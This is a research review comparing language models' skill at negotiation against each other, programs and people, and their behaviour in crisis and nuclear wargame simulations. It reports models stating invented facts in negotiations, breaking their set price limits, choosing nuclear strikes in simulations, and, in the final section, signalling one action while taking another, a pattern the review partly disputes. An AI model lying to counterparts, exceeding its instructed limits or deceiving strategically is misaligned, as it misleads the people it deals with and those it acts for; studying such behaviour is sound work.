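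Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured the effect of size by having six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, bargain with one another and with DeepSeek-R1. Larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers. All six came from the same family and generation, so the comparison isolates the effect of size better than comparing different developers' models would. But it doesn't show how much of the difference came from judgement and how much from compliance with limits, since the 7-billion-parameter model broke its limits more than twice as often as the 14-billion-parameter one.

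The researchers then estimated what a weaker model costs its user. They took 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing they compared, and used DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself as the baseline. A GPT-3.5 buyer paid 2% more than the baseline, while a GPT-3.5 seller got 14% less. The seller's profit falls by more than 14%, because its costs stay the same. A dealer who paid 80 for a car and would have sold it for 100 makes 6 instead of 20 if the price drops to 86.

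General ability predicted these results well. Models' combined negotiation scores had a correlation of 0.93 with their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but only 0.53 with their number of parameters. A Princeton senior thesis, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), also found that models with higher LMArena ratings generally got better payoffs in three other games, in which they divided items, negotiated a diplomatic accord or agreed on a shared budget. Signs that stronger models took more than a fair share were clearest in the first two games. In the budgeting game, the players' main problem was coordinating when money was scarce.

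GPT-4 Turbo is an exception. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) used the NegotiationArena selling game and counted any price above 50 as a win for the seller.

| | MMLU score | Games won as seller | Games won as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4 | 8% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.9 | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 64% | 50% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost the same exam score, but as a seller GPT-4 Turbo got an average price of only 44, compared with 54 for Gemini. As a buyer, GPT-4 Turbo was about as good as GPT-4o, so its weakness was specific to selling. The "GPT-4" that Bianchi and colleagues rated the best buyer was also an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. Jeon and colleagues told the models to act out personalities such as altruistic or cunning, which had a large effect on prices. But all the models played the same set of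 personalities, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. General ratings are a good guide to how models bargain on average, but they can be far off for one model in one role.

### Why a high deal rate can hide poor bargaining

Many studies report how often models reach a deal, but a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean greater skill. Suppose two sellers each negotiate 100 times to sell a machine that costs them 60.

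| | Deals | Average price | Profit per deal | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 95 | 63 | 3 | 285 |
| Seller B | 70 | 78 | 18 | 1,260 |

Seller A has the higher deal rate but earns less than a quarter as much. Total profit is the number of deals times the average profit per deal, and a seller can always close more deals by accepting less profit on each.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models closed more deals than most of the other models, but at thin margins. GPT-4.1 made 13 times GPT-3.5's total profit. GPT-4o mini had the highest margins but closed too few deals.

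Some negotiations should also end without a deal. In a fifth of Zhu, Sun and colleagues' trials, the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's cost, so no price could satisfy both limits. A deal rate above 80% would have meant that at least one model had violated its limit. A new generation that reaches more agreements than the last may be better at finding acceptable terms, or only more willing to accept worse ones.

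### A comparison with equilibrium play

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a game with a known solution to compare models. A seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (averaging 80 units) or low (averaging 40), but the seller knows that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds.

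The buyer has to do a calculation that is easy to get wrong. Demand varies with a standard deviation of 10, so a buyer who orders 80 units when demand is high will sell about 76 on average. Sometimes fewer than 80 customers turn up, and when more do, there is nothing left to sell them. The expected figures are:

- resale income: 60 × 76 = 4,560
- production cost: 30 × 80 = 2,400
- surplus: 4,560 − 2,400 = 2,160

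A payment of 3,480 would give each side 1,080. A buyer who assumes that all 80 units will sell expects an income of 4,800 and might agree to pay 4,600, which would lose the buyer 40.

Liang and Xu used a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and revises those beliefs as offers arrive. If the buyer goes first, its opening proposal reveals its level of demand, and the seller accepts the offer. If the seller goes first, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A low-demand buyer rejects it and proposes a smaller contract, which the seller accepts in round two. Bargaining therefore takes one round when the buyer opens and an average of 1.5 when the seller does, for an overall average of 1.25.

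The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in three tiers. The baseline tier consists of three older models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B. The middle tier has GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B, and the flagship tier has GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In the results below, each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| | Baseline | Middle | Flagship | Equilibrium |
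|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 96.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Average rounds | 2.75 | 2.93 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Efficiency (share of possible surplus) | 91.0% | 96.4% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Efficiency after a penalty for delay | 65.4% | 68.0% | 65.3% | 96.4% |
| Deals that lost money for one side | 19.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Buyer's share of surplus (range across models) | 40–53% | 42–67% | 38–91% | depends on patience |

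The largest improvement was a drop in money-losing deals. The two baseline models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), made most of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model in the same tier, had a rate of 2.9%. In about four-fifths of the money-losing deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected income, as in the example above. The prompt told the models to reject such contracts, so the improvement is in following instructions, whether because the models did the arithmetic better or paid closer attention to the rule.

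Better choices probably also contributed to the rise in efficiency. Across all nine models, the average shortfall from full efficiency was 4.6 percentage points. Poor terms in otherwise sound deals accounted for 2.9 of those points, failed negotiations for 1.1 and money-losing deals for 0.6.

The flagships came no closer to the equilibrium in how quickly they reached a deal. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, halfway between the right quantities for low and high demand. They should have aimed the offer at one kind of buyer, and correcting the compromise took extra rounds. Liang and Xu penalized delay by giving each side a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in round four is worth 0.9³, or 73%, of the same deal in round one. After this penalty, the flagships did no better than the baseline models. Liang and Xu treat the penalty as a stress test because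 a round between two models takes seconds. A company using the models would lose much less to delay than the table shows.

Discount factors also determine how the surplus should be split, because a more patient player can hold out for more. In equilibrium, the buyer gets about 91% of the surplus when the buyer is much more patient than the seller, and 13% when the seller is much more patient. When models played, the buyer got 71% and 40% in those two cases. The models responded to patience in the right direction but stayed too close to an even split, much as GPT-4 had done in NegotiationArena.

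Within OpenAI's line, the stronger model got more in either role. GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the surplus when it sold to GPT-5 mini, and GPT-5 mini kept 48% when it sold to GPT-5.2. This pattern didn't hold across companies, where models that are equally good at creating value can differ greatly in how much of it they keep for their users. Qwen3-Max came within about one percentage point of full efficiency against itself, but it kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other two flagships. Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer.

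### Language models against specialised programs

Programs written for bargaining are another fixed standard. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers negotiate prices. Each trader bargains with several others at once. A matching procedure then selects which agreed deals go ahead, so a carrier can agree on a price and still lose the business to a cheaper rival.

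Nine open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, competed against three programs on the same side of the market. One program concedes according to fixed rules. Another estimates how likely the other side is to accept each price and searches for the price with the best expected result. The third learned to imitate the second. The traders on the other side were also programs, including one that tests possible offers against estimates of its opponent's limit.

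The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons with the two stronger programs, and never did significantly better. They lost ten comparisons with the rule-based program and won four, and another four were unclear. Two of the wins came from models that seldom closed a deal. This was an advantage because a trader with no deal scores zero, while the rule-based carrier lost an average of $61 per negotiation. In the main tournament, which had no language models, that carrier found a partner 93% of the time but lost money, while the most profitable carrier program found one 79% of the time.

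Llama 3.3 70B was the best of the language models. As a shipper it earned $1,264 per negotiation, compared with $1,163 for the best of the three programs, but the difference could be due to chance. A DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size closed almost no deals because it kept exceeding the 90-second time limit on the researchers' single graphics card. The study is from November 2026, but its models are from 2024 and early 2025, and none was a frontier model even then. The results are no reason to think GPT-6.2 Astra would lose to the same programs, but the programs would be a useful baseline for testing it.

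### Whether rankings survive a change of game

Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote several versions of their six-party game, and Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested three newer models on every version. The figures below are the share of games that ended with a passing deal. GPT-4's scores come from the original study.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 81% | 55% | 80% | 85% |
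| Original game, reworded | 86% | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Game 1 | 65% | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 70% | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 86% | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Mistral Small nearly matched the leader in the original game, beat the other two new models in game 2, and came last in game 3 with no passing deals. The replication used only 20 games per model and version, so gaps of 10 or 20 points may be due to chance, but a fall from 80% to 0% is not. All the versions were about construction projects and had similar scoring statistics, so even small changes to a game can change how the models rank.

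The prompt also affected the results. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of including or omitting four parts of it, such as the instruction to plan ahead. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. Qwen led with every combination, by 20 to 85 points, but it never led on a stricter measure, whether the final deal satisfied all six parties.

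On that stricter measure, a simple program outperformed GPT-4 in the original game, satisfying everyone 47% of the time compared with 33%, and it did at least as well as GPT-4 in the other three games it played. The program gives each party a turn to adjust the latest proposal, one issue at a time, until it meets that party's minimum. A high score may therefore reflect methodical checking of options more than persuasion or insight into the other parties.

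The software also had faults that affected weaker models most. When a model left out a formatting tag, the program showed the model's private notes to the other parties, and the benchmark counted this as a leak by the model. If the final proposal was unreadable, the program scored the last readable one instead. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues fixed both faults.

Comparing a new model's score with an old published one is risky. Llama 2 13B reached a passing deal in 57% of games in the original study and 30% in the replication, and Mixtral 8x7B went from 65% to 30%. The replication used nominally the same models, but ran compressed copies of them with the corrected code. Both drops are larger than the 20-point gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is more trustworthy because it is very large and both scores come from one study. Later progress is harder to measure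 on this game because two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output already reach passing deals at least 90% of the time. They satisfy all six parties in only 55% to 65% of games, so that measure has more room to show improvement.

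## Negotiation with and on behalf of people

Tests against people anchor the rankings from model-only tournaments, and they show whether tactics that work on other models also work on people.

Researchers differ in how they choose the people they compare models with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI with human abilities, recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, has at least two experts attempt each task and counts only the best attempt. This choice can change whether a model appears to outperform people. The 23 student pairs in *PieArena* averaged 87.4% of the possible surplus, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. If their results roughly followed a bell curve, the better of two random pairs would average about 92%. A model that reached 90% would therefore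 beat the average pair but not the average for the better of two. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, therefore asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers found them.

### How PieArena works

In the scenarios Zhu and colleagues used, two parties exchange written messages for up to six rounds. Each party has private instructions, a walk-away value and a fixed formula for calculating what any contract is worth to it.

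| Scenario | What the parties negotiate | Who played |
|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | A job offer with several terms | Pairs of students; each model with a copy of itself |
| Hire Talent | A job offer with seven terms | Students against GPT-5; models against each other |
| Main Street | The price of a small property | Students against GPT-5 |
| Service Quote | The price of a contractor's work | Models against each other |
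| IP License | An upfront payment for an invention, and a bonus if regulators approve it | Models against each other |
| Site Purchase | A land sale that cannot satisfy both sides | Models with copies of themselves, as a screening test |

SnyderMed measures value created (efficiency), and the contests between different players measure value claimed (each side's share of the surplus). In IP License, the parties can create value because they disagree about the chance of approval. If the firm puts it at 10% and the inventor at 60%, a bonus of 100 paid on approval costs the firm 10 on average, by its own estimate, and is worth 60 to the inventor.

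Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models, of which 232 responded reliably. Each of these played both sides of Site Purchase six times. The buyer insists on full freedom to change how the site is used, and the seller insists on preserving its current use, so the parties should walk away. Eighty-three models failed to walk away at least once. Of the 149 that passed, only 20 completed six SnyderMed negotiations with matching final terms, no broken limits and a gain for both sides. Zhu and colleagues then dropped unstable models and near-duplicates, added frontier models released during the study, and ended up with 13. Because the screening removed so many models that broke rules, the 13 probably differ less in compliance than models in general do.

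### GPT-5 against trained students

The human data come from 167 sessions at the end of a negotiation course at one American business school. Student pairs account for 23 of these sessions. The other 144 were against GPT-5, with 89 sessions of Main Street and 55 of Hire Talent. The main analysis uses only sessions that ended in a deal and balances who spoke first.

| | Main Street (one price) | Hire Talent (seven terms) |
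|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's share of the surplus | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| 95% interval | 55.8% to 64.5% | 37.1% to 55.5% |
| Sessions analysed | 68 | 40 |
| Students' role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate |
| GPT-5 used planning software | In half the sessions | In all sessions |

On Main Street, the parties had a surplus of $200,000 to divide. GPT-5 took about $120,600 on average and the students about $79,400. GPT-5 was significantly ahead both with the planning software (62% of the surplus) and without it (58%). In Hire Talent, the students were slightly ahead, but not significantly (p = 0.27).

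GPT-5 was always the buyer on Main Street, which weakens the result because roles in these games are often unequal. In Service Quote, the other price negotiation, the fitted ratings imply that one role would take about 62% of the surplus if the two models were equally skilled. If buyers have a similar advantage on Main Street, GPT-5's lead could come entirely from its role. If sellers have the advantage, its score understates its skill. Having students play each other on Main Street would have settled this.

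The difference between 60% and 46% is also hard to interpret. Students played Main Street in class, but they did Hire Talent later, in their own time, after coaching on how to trade one term against another. They may have done better because of the coaching rather than because GPT-5 is weaker when there are more terms.

### Value created by each model

In SnyderMed, each model negotiated with a copy of itself 20 times. The table shows the average surplus in the negotiations that ended in a deal, with and without the software that tracks the talks and plans each round.

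| | Surplus, model alone | Deals out of 20 | Surplus, with planning software | Deals out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 19 | 97.0% | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 20 | 94.8% | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 94.3% | 18 | 94.1% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 19 | 94.1% | 18 |
| Student pairs | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 19 | 96.2% | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 18 | 89.5% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 19 | 90.3% | 20 |
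| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 20 | 86.0% | 12 |

Without the software, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were significantly better than the students. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three models not shown were significantly worse. OpenAI's and xAI's models improved clearly from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 and from Grok 3 to Grok 4. But Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than GPT-5 and Grok 4 even though it is newer, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a good result.

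The software helped weaker models most. Six models improved significantly, including Claude Opus 4.5, while the three leaders barely changed. But these averages leave out failed negotiations, and some models failed more often with the software. If failures count as zero, the software lowers Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 75% to 52% and Grok 3's from 81% to 72%, but still raises Claude Opus 4.5's from 76% to 90%. Some failures may be clerical, because a deal counted only if both copies recorded identical terms.

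### Value claimed, arithmetic and lies

When the 13 models played each other, Zhu and colleagues fitted a rating to the shares they took. Leaving aside role and speaking order, a model whose rating is d higher than its opponent's should take a share of

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Without planning software, GPT-5 came first with a rating of 0.222 and GPT-4.1 came ninth with −0.066. The difference is 0.288, so GPT-5 should take about 57% of the surplus when the two negotiate with each other. The newer GPT-5.2 came third with 0.010, significantly below GPT-5.

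Creating value and claiming it were different skills. Gemini 2.5 Flash created the least value when negotiating with a copy of itself but had the fourth-highest rating for claiming it. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first when there were several terms to trade and eleventh when only the price was negotiable.

The largest change between generations was in arithmetic. After each deal with several terms, a model had to report what the deal was worth to it.

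| Share of correct reports | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 5.4% | GPT-5: 99.6% |
| xAI | Grok 3: 15.3% | Grok 4: 93.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 12.0% | Gemini 3 Pro: 94.6% |

Accurate arithmetic doesn't guarantee good bargaining, since o4-mini was 95.8% accurate at arithmetic but had the lowest rating in the scenarios with several terms. The planning software made some models less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 80.0% to 56.8%, perhaps because it had more text to keep track of.

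Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 read the transcripts and count false factual claims, such as an invented deadline or a misstated budget. The counts per 100 messages were about 11 for Grok 4, 23 for GPT-5, 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 for GPT-5.2 and 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. Models often lied more when price was the only issue, with o4-mini's count rising from 6 to 47. Each extra lie per message was associated with only about 3 more percentage points of the surplus. These counts are rough, because even the two human annotators who checked a sample agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.64).

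### How far the claim of human parity goes

An early version of the paper described GPT-5's results as "AGI-level performance". The latest version concludes that several frontier models are competitive with trained human negotiators. For Hire Talent, it claims only that there is no evidence of a medium or larger difference. The 95% interval for the students' share of the surplus is wide, from 44.5% to 62.9%. A Bayesian test favoured parity over a difference by about three to one, which is moderate evidence.

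All the students came from one school, and only about half of those who reported their programme were MBA students. GPT-5 was the only model they faced. Newer models may do better, though GPT-5.2 has a lower rating. The students typed their messages, so they could not use tone of voice or read an opponent's face. The payoffs were fixed in advance, whereas real negotiators often have to work out what they want and keep dealing with the other side afterwards.

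Zhu and colleagues defend the choice of students by citing Herbst and Schwarz's *How Valid Is Negotiation Research Based on Student Sample Groups?* (2011), which compared untrained students, trained students and professionals. The trained students did better than the untrained ones, and the professionals did not significantly outperform the trained students. In a study of how entrepreneurs negotiate, Artinger and colleagues report that professionals outperform novices. This doesn't contradict the defence, because novices lack the training that the PieArena students had.

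Given this defence, the students are a reasonable stand-in for typical professionals. But the defence can't show that GPT-5 matches those professionals, because it combines two findings of no significant difference, each of which could have missed a real one. It also doesn't cover the best negotiators, who are the relevant standard for forecasting superhuman advisers.

Similar results can also come from different ways of playing. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, and then ran the same games with groups of models. In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% of the possible surplus and the models up to 62%. People proposed trades that looked fair but were often refused, while GPT-4o made generous offers that its copies usually accepted. People and models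 never played each other, so the results don't show how GPT-4o would have done against a person who took advantage of its generosity. A program written for the game reached up to 80%, so neither group was close to the best possible play.

### Claude agents in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested models negotiating on people's behalf. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 to spend in an office marketplace for second-hand goods. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. Agents based on Claude then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees again.

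Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees did not know about this difference. After one of the all-Opus runs, the employees actually exchanged the goods. The agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

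In the mixed runs, Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. When the two models sold the same item in different runs, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Using all four runs, Anthropic estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, or 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

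The employees mostly didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but not significantly. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be significant, so some of them may still have sensed it. A few dollars per item may also have mattered less to them than which items they got.

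Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 belong to the same generation, so the experiment measures how much a stronger model helps its user, not progress over time. The volunteers were colleagues in a friendly market, and none of them haggled in person for comparison, so they might have done better or worse than their agents.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Other studies found that instructions matter. Liang and Xu found that the split of the surplus depended most on how patient they prompted a model to be. In a competition between AI negotiators reported by MIT Sloan (2026), warmth was consistently associated with better outcomes. A request to "negotiate hard" may be too vague to change much, whereas patience affects when a model should accept an offer.

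### Advisers, delegates and mediators

A skilled adviser is useful only if people follow its advice. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 243 people in the same chip-trading game. Each person played three games with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which acted as an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own plans, or a delegate that moved for the player. Players could decline the help on any turn. Groups of only these agents had achieved 59.5% of the possible surplus, compared with 53.7% for groups of people without help.

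| | Change in group surplus (percentage points) | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 19% |

Only the delegate seemed to help, and its gain was not significant after correcting for the three kinds of help tested (p = 0.10). Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the adviser's poor result to the players, who often changed or ignored its suggestions in favour of cautious, even-looking trades. In the adviser games, accepted offers that used the AI's help created about a fifth more joint surplus than those the players devised themselves. Time pressure may have contributed to the poor result, because the model took about 11 seconds of each 60-second turn to reply. A client with a day to consider the advice might use it better.

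A model can also work for both sides. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, recruited 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Pairs adopted the proposal 87% of the time, and people who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. The proposals rarely changed the price but added other terms that the pairs had almost never thought to include.

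In PieArena, GPT-4.1 created less value than student pairs and almost always miscalculated what its deals were worth. It had an easier task as a mediator, because both sides could tell it what they wanted without fear that the other side would exploit the information. Yang and Nyarko did not compare it with a human mediator, who would have had the same advantage.

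## Crisis and nuclear simulations

Simulated crises between states rarely have as clear a measure of success as negotiations, where researchers can add up the surplus and see how the parties divided it. In the usual design, a model leads or advises a country in an invented dispute. On each turn it reads about the situation and picks from a fixed list of actions ranging from diplomacy to war, and the researchers score how far it escalates. Most of these studies do not try to judge whether the escalation was wise.

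### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of one model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days in each game. Some countries wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, and GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for everyone. Each model played ten games starting from a neutral situation, ten from an invasion and ten from a cyberattack.

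Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels and gave level x a score of

2^x − 4

This makes de-escalation worth −2, ordinary diplomacy 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear strike 60. A country that makes a peace offer and launches a violent attack on the same day scores 26. The table gives the average daily score per country in the games with a neutral start.

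| | Escalation score | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4 base model | 19.1 | 5.65% | 7.08% |

In one starting scenario, GPT-4's escalation score was about half of GPT-3.5's, and it was also well below GPT-3.5's in the other two. But the score partly depends on how many actions a model takes. Llama 2 Chat had the lowest score, even though it used nuclear weapons and GPT-4 did not, because it took only about a third as many actions.

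OpenAI had not yet trained the GPT-4 base model to follow instructions and avoid harm. The base model presumably had about as much knowledge of strategy as the finished GPT-4, yet 7% of its actions were nuclear strikes. The reason it gave for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison is imperfect because the base model could take in less of the game's history, but it suggests that the escalation score depends more on how a developer trains a model to behave than on the model's knowledge of strategy.

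All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Escalation scores sometimes rose by more than half in a day, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps.

Small changes to the set-up can affect results as much as a new generation of models. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral game with Mistral 7B, a small open model.

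| Change to the set-up | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The prompts added fewer than 50 words to about 1,800, and the more effective one lowered the score by slightly more than the 53% drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A prompt that asks for de-escalation strategies comes close to telling the model what to do, so the drop it produced is not evidence of better judgement. The result for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, also raises a doubt about the original ranking, because Rivera and colleagues ran Llama 2 Chat at 0.5 and the other models at 1.0. The lower setting may have contributed to Llama 2 Chat's low score.

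### Comparison with national-security experts

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 people from the military, government, intelligence and academia play a crisis simulation in 48 teams. In the simulation, a US aircraft carrier and its escorts face a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The players advise the president, whose priorities are, in order, protecting American lives, protecting the ships and avoiding escalation. In the first move, the players set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they plan a response after the weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The scenario has no nuclear options, and the researchers designed it so that no action is best.

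GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 games, writing out a discussion among six team members before choosing actions. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so by this measure the newer models resembled the experts less.

The models rank differently on how much their second move varied with their first. Expert teams acted aggressively in the second move 94% of the time if they had done so in the first, and 65% of the time if they had tried to de-escalate, a gap of 29 points. The gap was 26 points for GPT-4, 14 for GPT-4o and 13 for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 was closest to the experts on this measure.

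Resembling the experts does not show good judgement either. A model with better judgement than the experts would also differ from them, and this test could not distinguish it from a model with worse judgement. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalation, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not.

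The simulated discussions were poor because team members made short statements and almost always agreed, even when the prompt told them to debate. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's actions. The discussions improved from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-4 models, the clearest sign of progress between generations in this study.

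### A nuclear crisis between frontier models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power has more nuclear weapons and the other has the larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for 21 games in total.

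The models chose from 30 options, which Payne numbered from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (all-out nuclear war). They saw only verbal descriptions. On each turn, a model went through three stages:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and how far it could trust the opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do (the signal) and then chose what it would really do (the action).

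Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal and action only afterwards. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory. A side won by building a large enough lead in territory or by being ahead when time ran out.

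Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the others were open-ended with a limit of 40 turns. The wins and losses below exclude games in which a model played itself.

| | Open-ended | Deadline | All | Games in which it reached nuclear use or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 | 79% |

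GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline. If those six wins had been spread at random across the 12 games, it would have lost all four open-ended games only about 3% of the time. Weaker opponents don't explain the change either, because against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline.

Payne attributes the reversal to time pressure, but the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. One deadline scenario included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another the models read that all options must be considered because defeat would destroy the country's political system. GPT-5.2 may have responded to these instructions as well as to the deadline. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

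No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which models did 6.9% of the time. Threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lesser nuclear options and accidents raised them to the maximum. The study's best-known figure is 95%. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear threats, while Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Payne's count includes every action at the tactical level or higher, but two of the higher options are threats to destroy cities, so some of those games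 may have involved a threat and no strike.

### Deception and prediction

Payne argues that the models deceived one another deliberately. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level actions went beyond what it had signaled. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust when the stakes were low and exploiting it later.

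The scale alone could produce much of this pattern. An action matches if it is within 50 points of the signal. The options for conventional war are only 10 points apart, so a player could announce a border incursion (50), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still count as honest. The nuclear options are mostly 75 to 150 points apart, so a difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch. Sorting the turns by how extreme the action was also matters, because few options lie above a very high action. When signal and action differ there, the action will usually be higher, even for a player who picks both at random.

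Claude's overall rates avoid the sorting problem. Across all turns, Claude exceeded its signal 17.8% of the time and fell short 10.5% of the time, so it tended to do more than it announced, but this tendency was weaker than the breakdown by level suggests.

Payne's main example of deception by GPT-5.2 is weaker. In one game, after 18 turns of restraint, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear campaign (725) on turn 19 and chose exactly that, but an accident raised the action to all-out nuclear war (1000). Payne nevertheless describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint.

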